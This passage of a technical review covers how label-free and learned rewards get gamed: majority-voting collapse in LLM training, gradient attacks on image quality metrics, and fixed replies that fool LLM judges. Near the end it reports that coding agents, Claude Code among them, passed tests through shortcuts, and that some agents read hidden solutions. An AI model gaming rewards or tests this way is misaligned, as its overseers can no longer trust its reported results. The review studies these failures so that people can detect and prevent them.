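Here π is the new model, π_ref is a reference model, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference. Suppose the reference model gives the majority answer with probability p and the new model gives it with probability q. The reward only distinguishes texts that end in the majority answer from texts that do not. The penalty is smallest when the new model keeps the relative probabilities within each of these groups unchanged, so only q remains to be chosen. The objective becomes

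q − β [q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

Setting its derivative to zero gives

log(q/(1 − q)) = log(p/(1 − p)) + 1/β

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), which is about 2.72 when β = 1. An answer with a probability of 0.40 has odds of 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 2.72 gives odds of 1.81, which is a probability of 0.64. The table shows how the probabilities of this answer and another that starts at 0.30 change over successive rounds.

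| Round | Majority answer | Rival answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

Accuracy on this problem rises from 0.40 to 0.93 if the majority answer is right, and falls from 0.30 to 0.03 if the rival answer is right. The formula is the same in both cases because it does not contain the correct answer.

These figures assume that training reaches the optimum in every round and that each round's model becomes the reference for the next. With a fixed reference, the probability of the majority answer would stop at 0.64. He and colleagues prove that the probability of the majority answer approaches 1 even if training falls short of the optimum, as long as each update covers at least some minimum share of the distance to it and the majority answer stays the same throughout.

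They checked the assumptions on four problems, with 1,024 attempts at each. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7 and 15 per cent to at least 98.5 per cent in 50 steps. This was an easier test than normal training, which used only eight attempts per problem, so an answer that was almost as common could win the vote by chance. Normal training also had no KL penalty, so the theorem describes its tendency rather than the exact algorithm. The proof for the confidence rewards is only a sketch and does not cover self-certainty.

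The theorem treats each problem separately, and at its end point the model gives each problem its original majority answer. Such a model would be as accurate as the original majority vote, which is usually better than a single attempt, so the theorem does not by itself predict a collapse in accuracy. But a single network answers all the problems, so an update for one can change the preferred answer to another. In the TTRL experiment, these changes were mostly improvements. They can also make the answers to all problems converge, and Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model which gives every problem the same answer earns the maximum reward. This trivial solution gets 1 on every attempt, as a perfect model would.

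### Rising reward and falling accuracy

He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on DAPO. At first, training with majority voting matched or beat training on correct answers. Later, accuracy on competition problems fell while the majority reward kept rising. Reward accuracy, the share of attempts that received the correct reward, also fell.

Researchers varied four settings for each of five rewards and found that models eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings combined, training on the majority-voting reward collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

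Neither more attempts per problem nor a KL penalty prevented collapse. More attempts make the vote more reliable, but they also made collapse happen sooner. Runs with 32 attempts collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. He et al. attribute this to a conflict between the reward and the penalty. The formula above suggests a simpler explanation. At this strength 1/β is 200, so the optimum gives the majority answer a probability of almost 1 even with a fixed reference.

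A larger model did not help either, as Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter version. He et al. call eventual collapse inevitable. That claim goes further than their evidence, because one of their models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 for the whole run. That model had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, which is training on written examples.

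The researchers also trained the small model separately on each of 25 problems, using the average log-probability as the reward. They then looked at its greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token. In 22 runs, training made the model more confident without changing whether this answer was right. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

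Training a model on a problem where its most confident attempt is usually wrong can still help it with other problems. The researchers trained the model on six such problems, one at a time, and each time its greedy answers to the same two other problems changed from wrong to right. Those two answers had also improved when the model trained on them directly, so its confidence already favoured the right answers. The result shows that training can transfer to problems where confidence already favours the right answer, but not how common those problems are.

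### Short answers, repetition and one shared answer

The probability reward favours very short answers because it multiplies token probabilities, which are below 1. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a text of five tokens gets a reward of 0.59 and a text of 50 gets 0.005. In experiments by He and colleagues, the model became confident and brief. They suggest that averaging over the length of the text would probably reduce this bias.

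Averaging the log-probability over tokens, the suggested remedy for short answers, can reward repetition. Suppose a ten-token solution has an average log-probability of −1. If the model adds 90 repeated tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the average rises to −0.11, although the padding adds nothing to the solution. Padding also raises the token-level entropy reward, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. Both this reward and the trajectory-level entropy reward, which is the average log-probability, led to repetitive text. The Co-Reward paper, which proposes a method that uses rephrased questions, also gives examples of repetition.

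A reward based on majority voting depends only on the final answer, so a model can write anything before it. After 1,200 training steps on DAPO, Shafayat and colleagues' model answered 1 to every problem and added unrelated words. Its whole response to a question about perfect squares was the word "espionage", a dash and the answer 1. When the model collapsed, its reward and its distance from the original model suddenly rose.

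Rahman and colleagues found a stranger case when they trained Qwen2.5-3B by majority vote on science questions. In one response they print from step 846, the model correctly worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose. In another from the same step, it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. It then gave 0 as its final answer to both questions and received the full reward, because all its other attempts at each question also ended in 0. The model could still solve these problems, but training had led it to give final answers that didn't follow from its working.

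The evidence on self-certainty is conflicting. He et al. found that it was among the slowest rewards to degrade, along with majority voting, and that the number of attempts had little effect on it. In experiments by Rahman et al., it led to collapse in every setting, including with a mathematics model that remained stable under majority voting. The two groups used different models and problems, so self-certainty may be safe only under some conditions, which neither group identifies.

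### Collapse as a test of the starting model

If collapse depends on how often a model's preferred answers are right, how long a model trains before collapsing may reflect something about the model. He and colleagues define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 per cent. When all attempts at a problem agree on a wrong answer, each earns a reward of 1 when it should earn 0, so reward accuracy on that problem is zero. A value below 1 per cent means this has happened on almost every problem.

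The Model Collapse Step ranged from 14 to 195 across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, with settings chosen to speed up collapse. Models that collapsed later also tended to gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers. The Model Collapse Step predicted these gains better than a common measure based on how much a model improves when allowed 256 attempts at each problem. Measuring the step for all seven models took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs.

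The researchers state that the measure needs no ground truth, but their own definition requires it. Training needs no correct answers, but reward accuracy compares the majority rewards with the true ones, which cannot be calculated without the answers. The measure therefore saves computation, but it still needs labels. Seven models from only three families are also few for a claim about models in general.

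To find how the models' reasoning differed, Rahman and colleagues had another language model judge whether each solution's working supported its final answer. On mathematics, the working supported Llama's correct answers much less often than Qwen's, and Llama also reached its maximum training reward much faster. The researchers take this to mean that Llama was memorising answers.

To test whether better preparation would help, researchers trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. Training with majority voting as the reward then improved the model's accuracy on new problems, which it had not done for the standard instruction-tuned version. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not work. The researchers kept only reasoning that led to correct answers,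 so the preparation used ground truth even though the later stage did not.

### Early stopping, stored labels and smaller sets

The simplest precaution is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 per cent of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems, and used the correct answers to find the step at which accuracy peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so a small labelled sample was enough. Researchers cannot find the peak from the reward alone because the reward keeps rising afterwards.

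Another experiment used fixed labels. The original model votes once on each problem, and its answers serve as the labels throughout training. A model that always answers 1 then earns a reward only where the stored label is 1, so this constant answer no longer earns the best possible score. Training remained stable, and the resulting model was about as accurate as one trained with changing labels. However, wrong labels are never corrected during training.

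Storing labels is not enough if the model keeps learning from old attempts. In a deliberately extreme test, He and colleagues collected eight attempts at each of 1,024 problems, then made 1,024 updates using only those attempts. The majority reward reached 1, and accuracy on competition problems fell to zero.

Using a smaller training set can also prevent collapse. He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on each of several random samples of DAPO, ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems. Runs on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did.

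Shafayat and colleagues suggest this is because a small set of problems soon stops changing the model. Each update depends on the difference between an attempt's reward and the average reward for that problem. Once all the attempts at a problem agree, they all earn 1, so the differences are zero and the problem has no further effect. A large set keeps supplying new problems on which the attempts disagree. The paper also reports that the model had moved about twice as far from its starting point after training on 512 problems as after training on 32.

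This makes majority voting better suited to test-time training, where a model adapts to a small set of problems before answering them. On 40 problems from another competition, AMC 2023, He and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then level off, and it also rose on AIME 2024. The gains are smaller when the baseline is a majority vote from the original model. Shafayat and colleagues compared majority answers before and after test-time training and found a noticeable but fairly limited improvement.

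Training on easier problems had a similar effect to training on fewer. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO on which the original model's attempts agreed most, which can be selected without labels. Three passes over this third did not lead to collapse, and accuracy came close to that of training on the whole set with correct answers. They also tried the third that the original model solved most often, which can be identified only with correct answers. There the reward quickly levelled off at about 0.9, leaving little disagreement to learn from. They accept that collapse could still occur in a longer run.

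Co-Reward adds rephrased questions. In the formula that He and colleagues give, an answer earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to a rephrased version. This penalises answers that depend on the wording, but a model that answers 0 to every question, including the rephrased ones, still earns both points.

An August 2026 position paper argues for training models for self-consistency. The experiments above support such training in short runs, on small or easy sets, and with models that are already good at the task, but they do not support leaving it to run without correct answers to check it against.

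### External checks and a model that marks its own work

For some tasks, a program can check an answer without knowing it in advance. It can run code against tests, verify a formal proof, or compare a proposed integral with numerical values at sample points. These checks depend on the problem, so a constant answer fails them, and they don't become less reliable as the model changes. He et al. consider such external rewards more promising for long training runs. The checks can still miss errors, for example when incorrect code passes an incomplete set of tests.

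The supporting experiment uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 make 22 as 3 × 5 + 7. Two small Qwen models trained on 4,000 puzzles. After writing a solution, the model received a second prompt to check it and reply True or False.

He et al. describe the reward ambiguously. They call the model's verdict the reward used in training, but they also write that a ground-truth scoring function computed the reward scores. Their results show that the training reward was the model's own verdict. Reward accuracy, the agreement between the training reward and the true one, dropped around step 200 and later stabilised above 0.5. If the scoring function had supplied the training reward, agreement would have been perfect throughout. They used the scoring function to reward a comparison run and to measure how often the model's verdicts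 were right.

The experiment is poor evidence for external checks because the judge was the model in training rather than a calculator. A model that replied True to every solution would earn the maximum reward. An accuracy just above 0.5 would also be unimpressive, since random verdicts would be right half the time.

The results are still better than those of the confidence rewards. The true reward kept rising during training, and accuracy on new puzzles was much higher than with the trajectory-level entropy reward. An instruction-tuned version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from above 60 per cent to above 80. It worked with both checking prompts tested, while the base version worked with only one. However, checking a sum is much easier than finding it, and the experiment does not test problems where checking is also hard.

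Another option is to use a separate scoring model, such as a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. People usually train these models on steps labelled right or wrong. In May 2026 researchers reported that a language model took longer to exploit a process reward model trained without labels than one trained with them. The delay leaves more time for useful training, but deciding when to stop still requires some known correct answers.

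## Learned quality scores for images and text

Researchers can score a model's outputs with a separate network instead of rewarding the model for its confidence or for agreement among its outputs. They usually train this network on human ratings, then use it as a label-free objective to score images or text that nobody has rated.

The formula for roughness is one line of algebra, and anyone who reads it can work out that a flat line scores 0. A learned score depends on millions of weights, so nobody can find its best-scoring output by reading them. Researchers have to search for bad outputs that score well, often with the same gradient methods that train networks, and failing to find any does not prove that none exist.

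### The Inception Score

Salimans and colleagues proposed the Inception Score in 2016 to evaluate image generators. It relies on Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For each generated image x, the network gives a probability p(y|x) for every class y. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, state the formula as

IS = exp( average over x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

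where p(y) is the average of p(y|x) over all the generated images. An image of one clear object should get a confident classification, and a varied set of images should cover many classes. The logarithm of the score is the entropy of p(y) minus the average entropy of p(y|x), so both properties raise it.

A generator that always returns the same image gets the lowest possible score. Its p(y|x) equals p(y), so the divergence is 0 and the score is e⁰ = 1. But suppose a generator stores 1,000 fixed images, one for each class, and returns them in turn. If the network classifies each one with probability 1, then p(y) is 1/1,000 for every class, and the divergence for each image is

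1 × ln(1 / (1/1,000)) = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91

The score is therefore e^6.91, or 1,000. No generator can score higher, because the entropy of 1,000 classes cannot exceed ln 1,000. This generator can draw only one picture of each kind of dog, yet its score is far above the 63 to 66 that Barratt and Sharma calculated for 50,000 real ImageNet photographs using different versions of the network.

That solution can be derived from the formula alone, but the formula doesn't show that the 1,000 images can be meaningless. Barratt and Sharma started from random noise and changed the pixels in up to 100 small steps, each in the direction that raised the probability of a chosen class. The resulting images scored 986, while the highest published score at the time was around 10. When they started from the output of an existing generator, the images scored about 900 but looked no more natural than before.

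Their one-dimensional example shows why extreme outputs score highest. Two classes of numbers follow bell curves centred on −1 and 1, each with a variance of 2. The best possible classifier gives 1 only a 0.73 probability of belonging to the upper class, but gives 10 a probability above 0.9999. A generator that alternates between −10 and 10, values that almost never occur in the data, therefore scores almost 2, the maximum for two classes, while the true data score about 1.2.

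The score also depends on network details unrelated to the images. Two implementations of Inception v3, with accuracies of 77.2 and 77.7 per cent, produced scores of 9.7 and 10.9 for the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Barratt and Sharma point out that a gap this large could explain published claims of progress.

The main successor for comparing generators was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced in 2017. It takes the network's internal activations for a set of real images and a set of generated ones, and compares their means μ and covariances Σ:

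FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID is better. The covariances partly capture the variation among real dogs or real cars, which one fixed image per class would lack. But FID needs a collection of real images, and a generator that outputs that same collection gets a perfect score of 0. Barratt and Sharma warn that a generator can score well on most measures of this kind by copying training images.

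For text-to-image generators, *FinPercep-RM* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a later move from FID and CLIPScore to networks trained on human preferences. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. *A Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to Online Selection and Evaluation of Generative Models* (2024) still calls the Inception Score a standard metric.

### Raising a quality score without improving the picture

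A no-reference image quality measure takes one picture and predicts how people would rate it. Engineers use such measures to compare compression and restoration programs when no clean original exists. To attack a measure f, a program starts with a picture x and looks for a similar picture x′ with a higher score:

maximise f(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the change small. The simplest attack changes every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the score:

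x′ = x + ε · sign(∇f(x))

Tiny changes add up because a picture contains many values. A 299-by-299-pixel colour picture has 268,203. If shifting each value by one brightness level adds a millionth to the score, shifting them all adds about 0.27, a large gain on a scale from 0 to 1.

In *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023) ran nine attacks on 15 measures. They rescaled the measures so that ordinary pictures scored between 0 and 1, then calculated how much each attack raised the scores. Every measure was vulnerable. The table gives the average gain for six of them and the shift in their scores under an attack that repeats the gradient step many times. The shift is an energy distance, which compares all the scores before and after the attack.

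| Measure | Average gain, all attacks | Shift under repeated gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.104 | 1.403 |
| NIMA | 0.170 | 1.203 |
| RankIQA | 0.184 | 1.063 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.256 | 0.836 |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | 0.521 | 1.190 |
| FPR | 2.591 | 3.344 |

Antsiferova and colleagues list MANIQA among the safer choices, and it has the smallest average gain. Three of the nine attacks add one fixed pattern to every picture, and these lowered MANIQA's scores, which pulls its average down. Under repeated gradient steps, it ranks only 12th of 15. Training also takes repeated gradient steps, so the second column is the better guide for anyone who plans to train against a measure.

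Only human viewers can establish whether a picture has improved along with its score. In *IOI*, Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2024) designed an attack that confines its changes to fine detail in textured areas, where people are less likely to notice them. They applied it and several earlier attacks to 12 three-second videos, adjusting the strengths so that each attack raised the PaQ-2-PiQ score by about the same amount, on average 15 per cent of the score's range. Then 685 people watched pairs of videos and chose the better-looking one in each pair, giving 8,220 answers.

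The new attack got a quality rating of 2.97, compared with 2.16 for the best earlier attack and 0.19 for the worst, a fixed pattern. Videos with about equal gains in PaQ-2-PiQ therefore looked very different to people. The "I" in the attack's name stands for "invisible", but the published ratings compare only the attacked videos with one another, so they show that this attack is less visible than the others but don't show that viewers cannot see it.

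### Defences and attackers who know about them

Resizing the attacked frames before scoring them cut the gain from 14.6 per cent to 1 per cent, but the attack had not allowed for resizing. In *Guardians of Image Quality*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2024) tested 25 defences against 14 attacks on seven measures, using 1,000 photographs with human ratings. For some defences, they also let the attacker calculate gradients through the defence.

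The table covers five defences that alter the picture before the measure scores it. Shifts are percentages of the measure's range. The last column gives the rank correlation between scores and human ratings on unattacked pictures, because a defence that ruins the measure is of little use.

| Defence | Shift, attacker unaware | Shift, attacker aware | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
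| None | 60.3% | – | 0.75 |
| Mirroring | 9.8% | 88.3% | 0.77 |
| Resizing | 14.1% | 81.1% | 0.69 |
| JPEG compression (differentiable version) | 11.9% | 32.4% | 0.73 |
| Rotation | 10.7% | 19.2% | 0.67 |
| DiffPure | 17.5% | 27.6% | 0.57 |

Mirroring the picture works against an attacker who doesn't know about it, because the attack pattern no longer lines up with the parts of the network it was made for. An attacker who does know can make a pattern for the mirrored picture instead. Rotation resists informed attackers better, probably because the angle is random. DiffPure, which adds noise to the picture and removes it with a diffusion model, also resists them fairly well, but it takes over two seconds per picture and discards detail that the measure depends on.

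Some defences guarantee a limit on how far a change below a stated size can move the score. They score many noisy copies of a picture and combine the results. The best of these defences kept a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings under attack. They are slow, and Gushchin and colleagues could test them on only ten pictures per attack. The researchers conclude that no defence works in every scenario.

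A program that trains a network to optimise a defended quality score is in the same position as an attacker who knows the defence, because the defence is part of the score.

### Restoration models trained on quality measures

Super-resolution programs turn a small or blurred picture into a larger, sharper one. Many sharp pictures shrink to the same small one, so the program has to invent detail. A quality measure seems a natural way to reward convincing detail. In *Can No-Reference Quality-Assessment Methods Serve as Perceptual Losses for Super-Resolution?*, Kashkarov, Chistov and colleagues (2024) found that training video models directly on such measures produced visible artefacts, though a different training procedure reduced them.

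Liu and colleagues had the same problem with reinforcement learning. When they used CLIP-IQA or MANIQA as the reward, their model's scores rose while its pictures developed local defects and a painted look. They blame the single overall score, which hardly changes when a small part of the picture is wrong.

Their replacement also outputs a map of where the defects are. To train it, they made 30,000 mixed pictures by pasting patches of generated pictures into real photographs, which gave them ground truth for where each defect was. They also required the real photograph to score above the mixed picture, and the mixed picture above the fully generated one. The stricter reward initially made learning unstable, so they started with the simple score and introduced the map in stages.

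*QualiTeacher* (2026) traced a faint grid in a few restored pictures to the quality measure it used, MUSIQ. A competing method that also used MUSIQ produced grids more often. The researchers suspected that MUSIQ had learned to associate sharp, repeating textures with quality because the good photographs in its training data often contain them. When they replaced MUSIQ with another measure, TOPIQ, the grids vanished. Nobody had predicted the grids from MUSIQ's design, and TOPIQ may have other weaknesses.

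Retraining a measure on the new kind of picture can make it less accurate on others. *DISRQAD* (2026) fine-tuned ten quality measures on super-resolution pictures. Most then agreed better with human ratings of such pictures, but they became much worse at judging other kinds of distortion.

In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Restoration Models via Difficulty-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with IQA Reward*, Xu, Chu and colleagues (2025) reward restored pictures with DeQA-Score, a quality measure built on a language model that can read images. They report that this improved results on low light, rain and two kinds of blur. They found that rewarding closeness to the true picture brought little benefit, because earlier training had already minimised that distance.

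They argue that true pictures score higher than restored ones, so raising the score should move the output towards the true picture. True pictures did score higher in their comparison, but as the smoothing example showed, a relationship among existing outputs may not hold once a model is trained to raise the score. As a second safeguard, their method applies the quality reward mainly to outputs that are still far from the true picture, and ordinary training on the true pictures takes over as the output gets closer.

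When no correct high-resolution image exists, the low-resolution input can serve as a weaker check. *Perceptual Weight Space Programming for Diffusion Super-Resolution* (2026) proposes a reward that combines MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA with two penalties. The first penalizes clipped brightness and exaggerated edges. The second is a data-fidelity term that shrinks the output and compares it with the input. The protocol keeps two other measures and blinded human comparisons out of the training reward. It does not yet have results.

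### Image generators trained on predicted preferences

A text-to-image generator has even more freedom than a restoration program, because its output need not match an input image. Researchers often train these generators to score highly on HPS, a network that predicts which image people would prefer. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the HPSv2 score kept rising while the images became heavily over-saturated from about training step 160. Training on another reward, UnifiedReward, pushed the images towards an unnaturally dark style.

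The paper attributes the problem to how the training method compares scores. The method generates several images for a prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Four images with scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 get values of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Images with scores of 0.701, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.699 get the same values, although the differences between them are probably noise. Once all the images score about the same, training therefore amplifies meaningless differences. The paper proposes rewarding each image by how often it wins direct comparisons with the others.

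In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro on several rewards, separately and in one combination. Training on HPS led to garish colours, while rewards for containing the right objects led to plain scenes with the objects in the middle. Every reward, including the combination, led to structural errors such as duplicated limbs and bent tennis rackets.

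The researchers then tested whether the scores could detect such errors. They collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were for the same prompt, and people had marked one as containing artefacts and the other as free of them.

| Score | Higher for the clean image | Tie | Higher for the faulty image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
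| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

MANIQA did worse than chance, and DeQA and HPS did hardly better. The researchers' own remedy, ArtifactReward, is a language model used to detect unrealistic artefacts in images. They tuned its instructions on about 200 labelled images of this kind, so the comparison favours it.

Adding ArtifactReward to HPS training raised the realism score on a separate benchmark, WISE, from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Training on HPS alone still improved on the original generator, which scored 0.36 for realism and 0.38 for aesthetics on WISE. This complicates the case against the older rewards. Either the gains outweighed the structural errors, or the benchmark also failed to detect those errors.

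Training can also raise some scores while lowering others. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a generator on CLIP, which measures the match between image and text, and tracked three other scores. After 400 steps, CLIP had risen by 7.3 per cent and a score called ICT by 6.2 per cent, while HPS had fallen by 2.8 per cent and another preference score, HP, by 4.4 per cent. ICT and HP moved in opposite directions even though they predict human choices about equally well, with accuracies of 87.6 and 88.5 per cent on existing images.

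Ba and colleagues attribute part of the problem to using one target for all prompts, since some prompts allow much higher scores than others. Their method generates several images per prompt and aims for the best combinations of scores among them. A language model also checks for early signs of damage, and the program can then drop the reward responsible and return to an earlier version of the generator. They report that people preferred the results nearly 80 per cent of the time. These human judgements are direct evidence that the remedy works, but their evidence that CLIP training does harm comes from other learned scores.

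*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) replaces the single score with written criteria. In its example, an image optimised for HPSv3 got a high reward despite not matching details of the prompt. The paper finds that standard rewards put too much weight on bright light, high contrast and people in the centre of the frame. Scoring each requirement separately makes it easier to see which ones an image fails.

### Language models as judges of text

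Scores for text have the same difficulty. Some measures score translations and summaries without comparing them to a human-written version. In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022), Deutsch, Dror and Roth argue that using such a measure amounts to evaluating one text generator with another.

A measure can score a translation by the probability that a translation model assigns to it. If the model assigns 0.5 to its most probable translation and 0.2 to a better human translation, the human translation scores lower. No translation can score higher than the model's most probable one, so anyone can get a top score by running the same model and submitting its output. Deutsch and colleagues found that such measures favour systems similar to the measure's own model and can penalise better texts, including human ones. They recommend using these measures to diagnose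 problems, not to measure progress.

Chatbot benchmarks commonly use a large language model as the judge. The judge reads an instruction and one or two replies, then scores a reply or picks the better one. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues submitted a null baseline, a program that ignores the instruction and always returns the same non-answer. They designed the text's layout to confuse the judge's comparison and used a random search to strengthen the effect.

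| Benchmark | Result for the fixed reply |
|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 86.5% length-controlled win rate |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 83.0 out of 100 |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 out of 10 |

These results would have put the program at or near the top of each ranking. The researchers found the text without using the benchmarks' questions, so keeping the questions secret would not have prevented the trick. Rewording the judge's instructions and filtering out improbable text were not reliable defences either. A high win rate alone is therefore not evidence that a system answered the questions. But a person would notice the trick after reading two replies, so the result does not mean that the rankings of ordinary chatbots are wrong.

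Benchmark makers had already dealt with a milder form of gaming, which exploits judges' tendency to favour long replies. In 2024 AlpacaEval began to estimate what the win rate would be if both replies were equally long. The fixed reply's 86.5 per cent win rate includes this correction. Arena-Hard-Auto added a similar control for style, and its second version, released in 2025, uses new questions and newer judges. An old trick may not work on a new judge, but someone can repeat the search using that judge.

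Giving the judge the correct answer does not fully solve the problem. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao and colleagues asked language models to decide whether a reply matched a known solution. The models often accepted replies that were only a single punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase with no solution after it. The researchers had noticed the weakness when a model in training collapsed to writing such openings and still earned rewards. They made a judge much more resistant by training it on empty openings labelled as wrong, which they could do only because they had already found the weakness.

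## Tests for gaming and checks against ground truth

Researchers can test a score for weaknesses before they rely on it. Some tests need no correct answers, and others need a few. Each test can miss failures that another would catch.

### Scoring something useless

The easiest test, which requires only the scoring program, is to score null baselines: a constant output, the input returned unchanged, random output, and real outputs shuffled so that each is paired with the wrong input. If a useless method scores about as well as the methods under comparison, the score is no evidence that they work. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) likewise states that AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, must not be able to earn a benchmark's score without the ability it is meant to measure.

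The benchmark τ-bench has an agent handle requests from customers of an airline or a retailer, and its scorer mainly checks the final state of the company's database. In some tasks the agent should refuse the request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the retail ones.

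The formula for a score can cause the same problem. R-Judge asks models to label 571 records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe, and ranks them by F1. This is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged records that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flags). If a share π of the records is unsafe, answering "unsafe" every time gives a precision of π and a recall of 1, so

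F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

If 52.7 per cent of records are unsafe, labelling every record unsafe gives an F1 of 0.69. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that this constant answer outranked five of 21 real models. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe records and the accuracy on unsafe ones, is 0.5, the same as guessing.

A null baseline reveals a weakness only if the baseline happens to exploit that weakness. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* used deliberate design and a random search to produce its fixed reply, and a blank reply might have revealed nothing.

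### Changing the input and examining what the method removed

Another test is to swap the inputs and see whether the outputs change. A language model that answers 1 to every problem fails. The test misses distorting solutions and methods that return their input unchanged, because those outputs change with the input. It can also raise a false alarm when two inputs should have the same output. A more precise version changes one irrelevant property at a time, such as a random word at the end of a film review, and checks that the answer stays the same.

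To check a program that removes noise from data, a tester can subtract the output from the input and look for a pattern in the remainder. Speckle noise multiplies the image, so the tester instead divides the input by the output to get the ratio image. Both checks require some knowledge of what the noise should look like.

The signals from the first section show why the test also needs plenty of data. Cleaning 2, 4, 3, 5 into 2, 3, 4, 5 correctly removes 0, 1, −1, 0. Smoothing the real jump 2, 2, 5, 5 into the same ramp removes 0, −1, 1, 0. The two remainders differ only in sign, so neither looks more like noise. Across a hundred upward jumps, though, noise would leave both patterns about equally often, while smoothing would leave the second one every time. The test fails if the program adds invented noise, because the remainder then has no pattern.

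### Raising the pressure and watching a second measure

Gaming often appears only under strong optimisation, so it helps to increase the pressure gradually:

1. Choose a second measure that the optimiser does not use.
2. Optimise a little, with few training steps or few candidates to choose from.
3. Record both measures.
4. Increase the pressure and repeat.

If the second measure gets worse while the score keeps improving, the optimiser has probably started to game the score.

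*SpecBench* (2026) measures gaming by coding agents with two sets of tests, one visible to the agent and one hidden. The measure is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden tests. A program that passes 95 per cent of the visible tests and 60 per cent of the hidden tests has a gap of 0.35.

A gap of zero between visible and hidden test scores does not prove that a program is sound. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard problems and left the test files where the agents could read and edit them. Because the tests covered too few situations, three of Claude Code's submissions passed every visible and hidden test with shortcuts that do not solve the problem in general. A few honest submissions also failed a hidden test.

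The second measure also has to cover the part that matters. *Assessment of a commercially available automatic deformable registration system* describes a patient who was scanned once on a curved couch and once on a flat one. The program made the scans more similar overall by reshaping the patient's back, but it left a visible shift of the prostate essentially uncorrected. Overall similarity did not show this problem, but measurements based on the prostate's outline did, because they hardly changed.

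*EvalStop* (2026) compares rules for stopping reinforcement learning from human feedback when a run starts to game its reward. For a rule based on a separate evaluation, 98.3 per cent of stops were correct, and it stopped 1.5 per cent of healthy runs. A rule based only on the training loss caught 38.3 per cent of the gaming runs and stopped 24.7 per cent of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off in both. Stopping every run at a fixed point saved the most computing time but ended 64.5 per cent of the healthy runs too early.

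### Scoring the correct answer and recovering a planted change

A tester who has a few correct answers can score them under the proxy. An output that scores better than the correct answer is suspect, as with event collapse. But the comparison can mislead if the supposed correct answer is wrong, and it can miss a useless output that only ties with the correct one.

A tester who lacks correct answers can create them by applying a known distortion to clean data, running the method and comparing the result with the original. Ganzetti and colleagues did this by multiplying a simulated brain image by a known shading field.

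The same procedure can test a scorer. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that corrupting one database entry in a successful τ-bench run lowered its score from 1.0 to 0. That was the correct result, but an empty run still passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks.

Planting reveals only the kinds of failure that designers anticipated. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) checks whether agents open a hidden solution or read the tests. Every flag corresponds to a real access, but agents may cheat in other ways, so the paper treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

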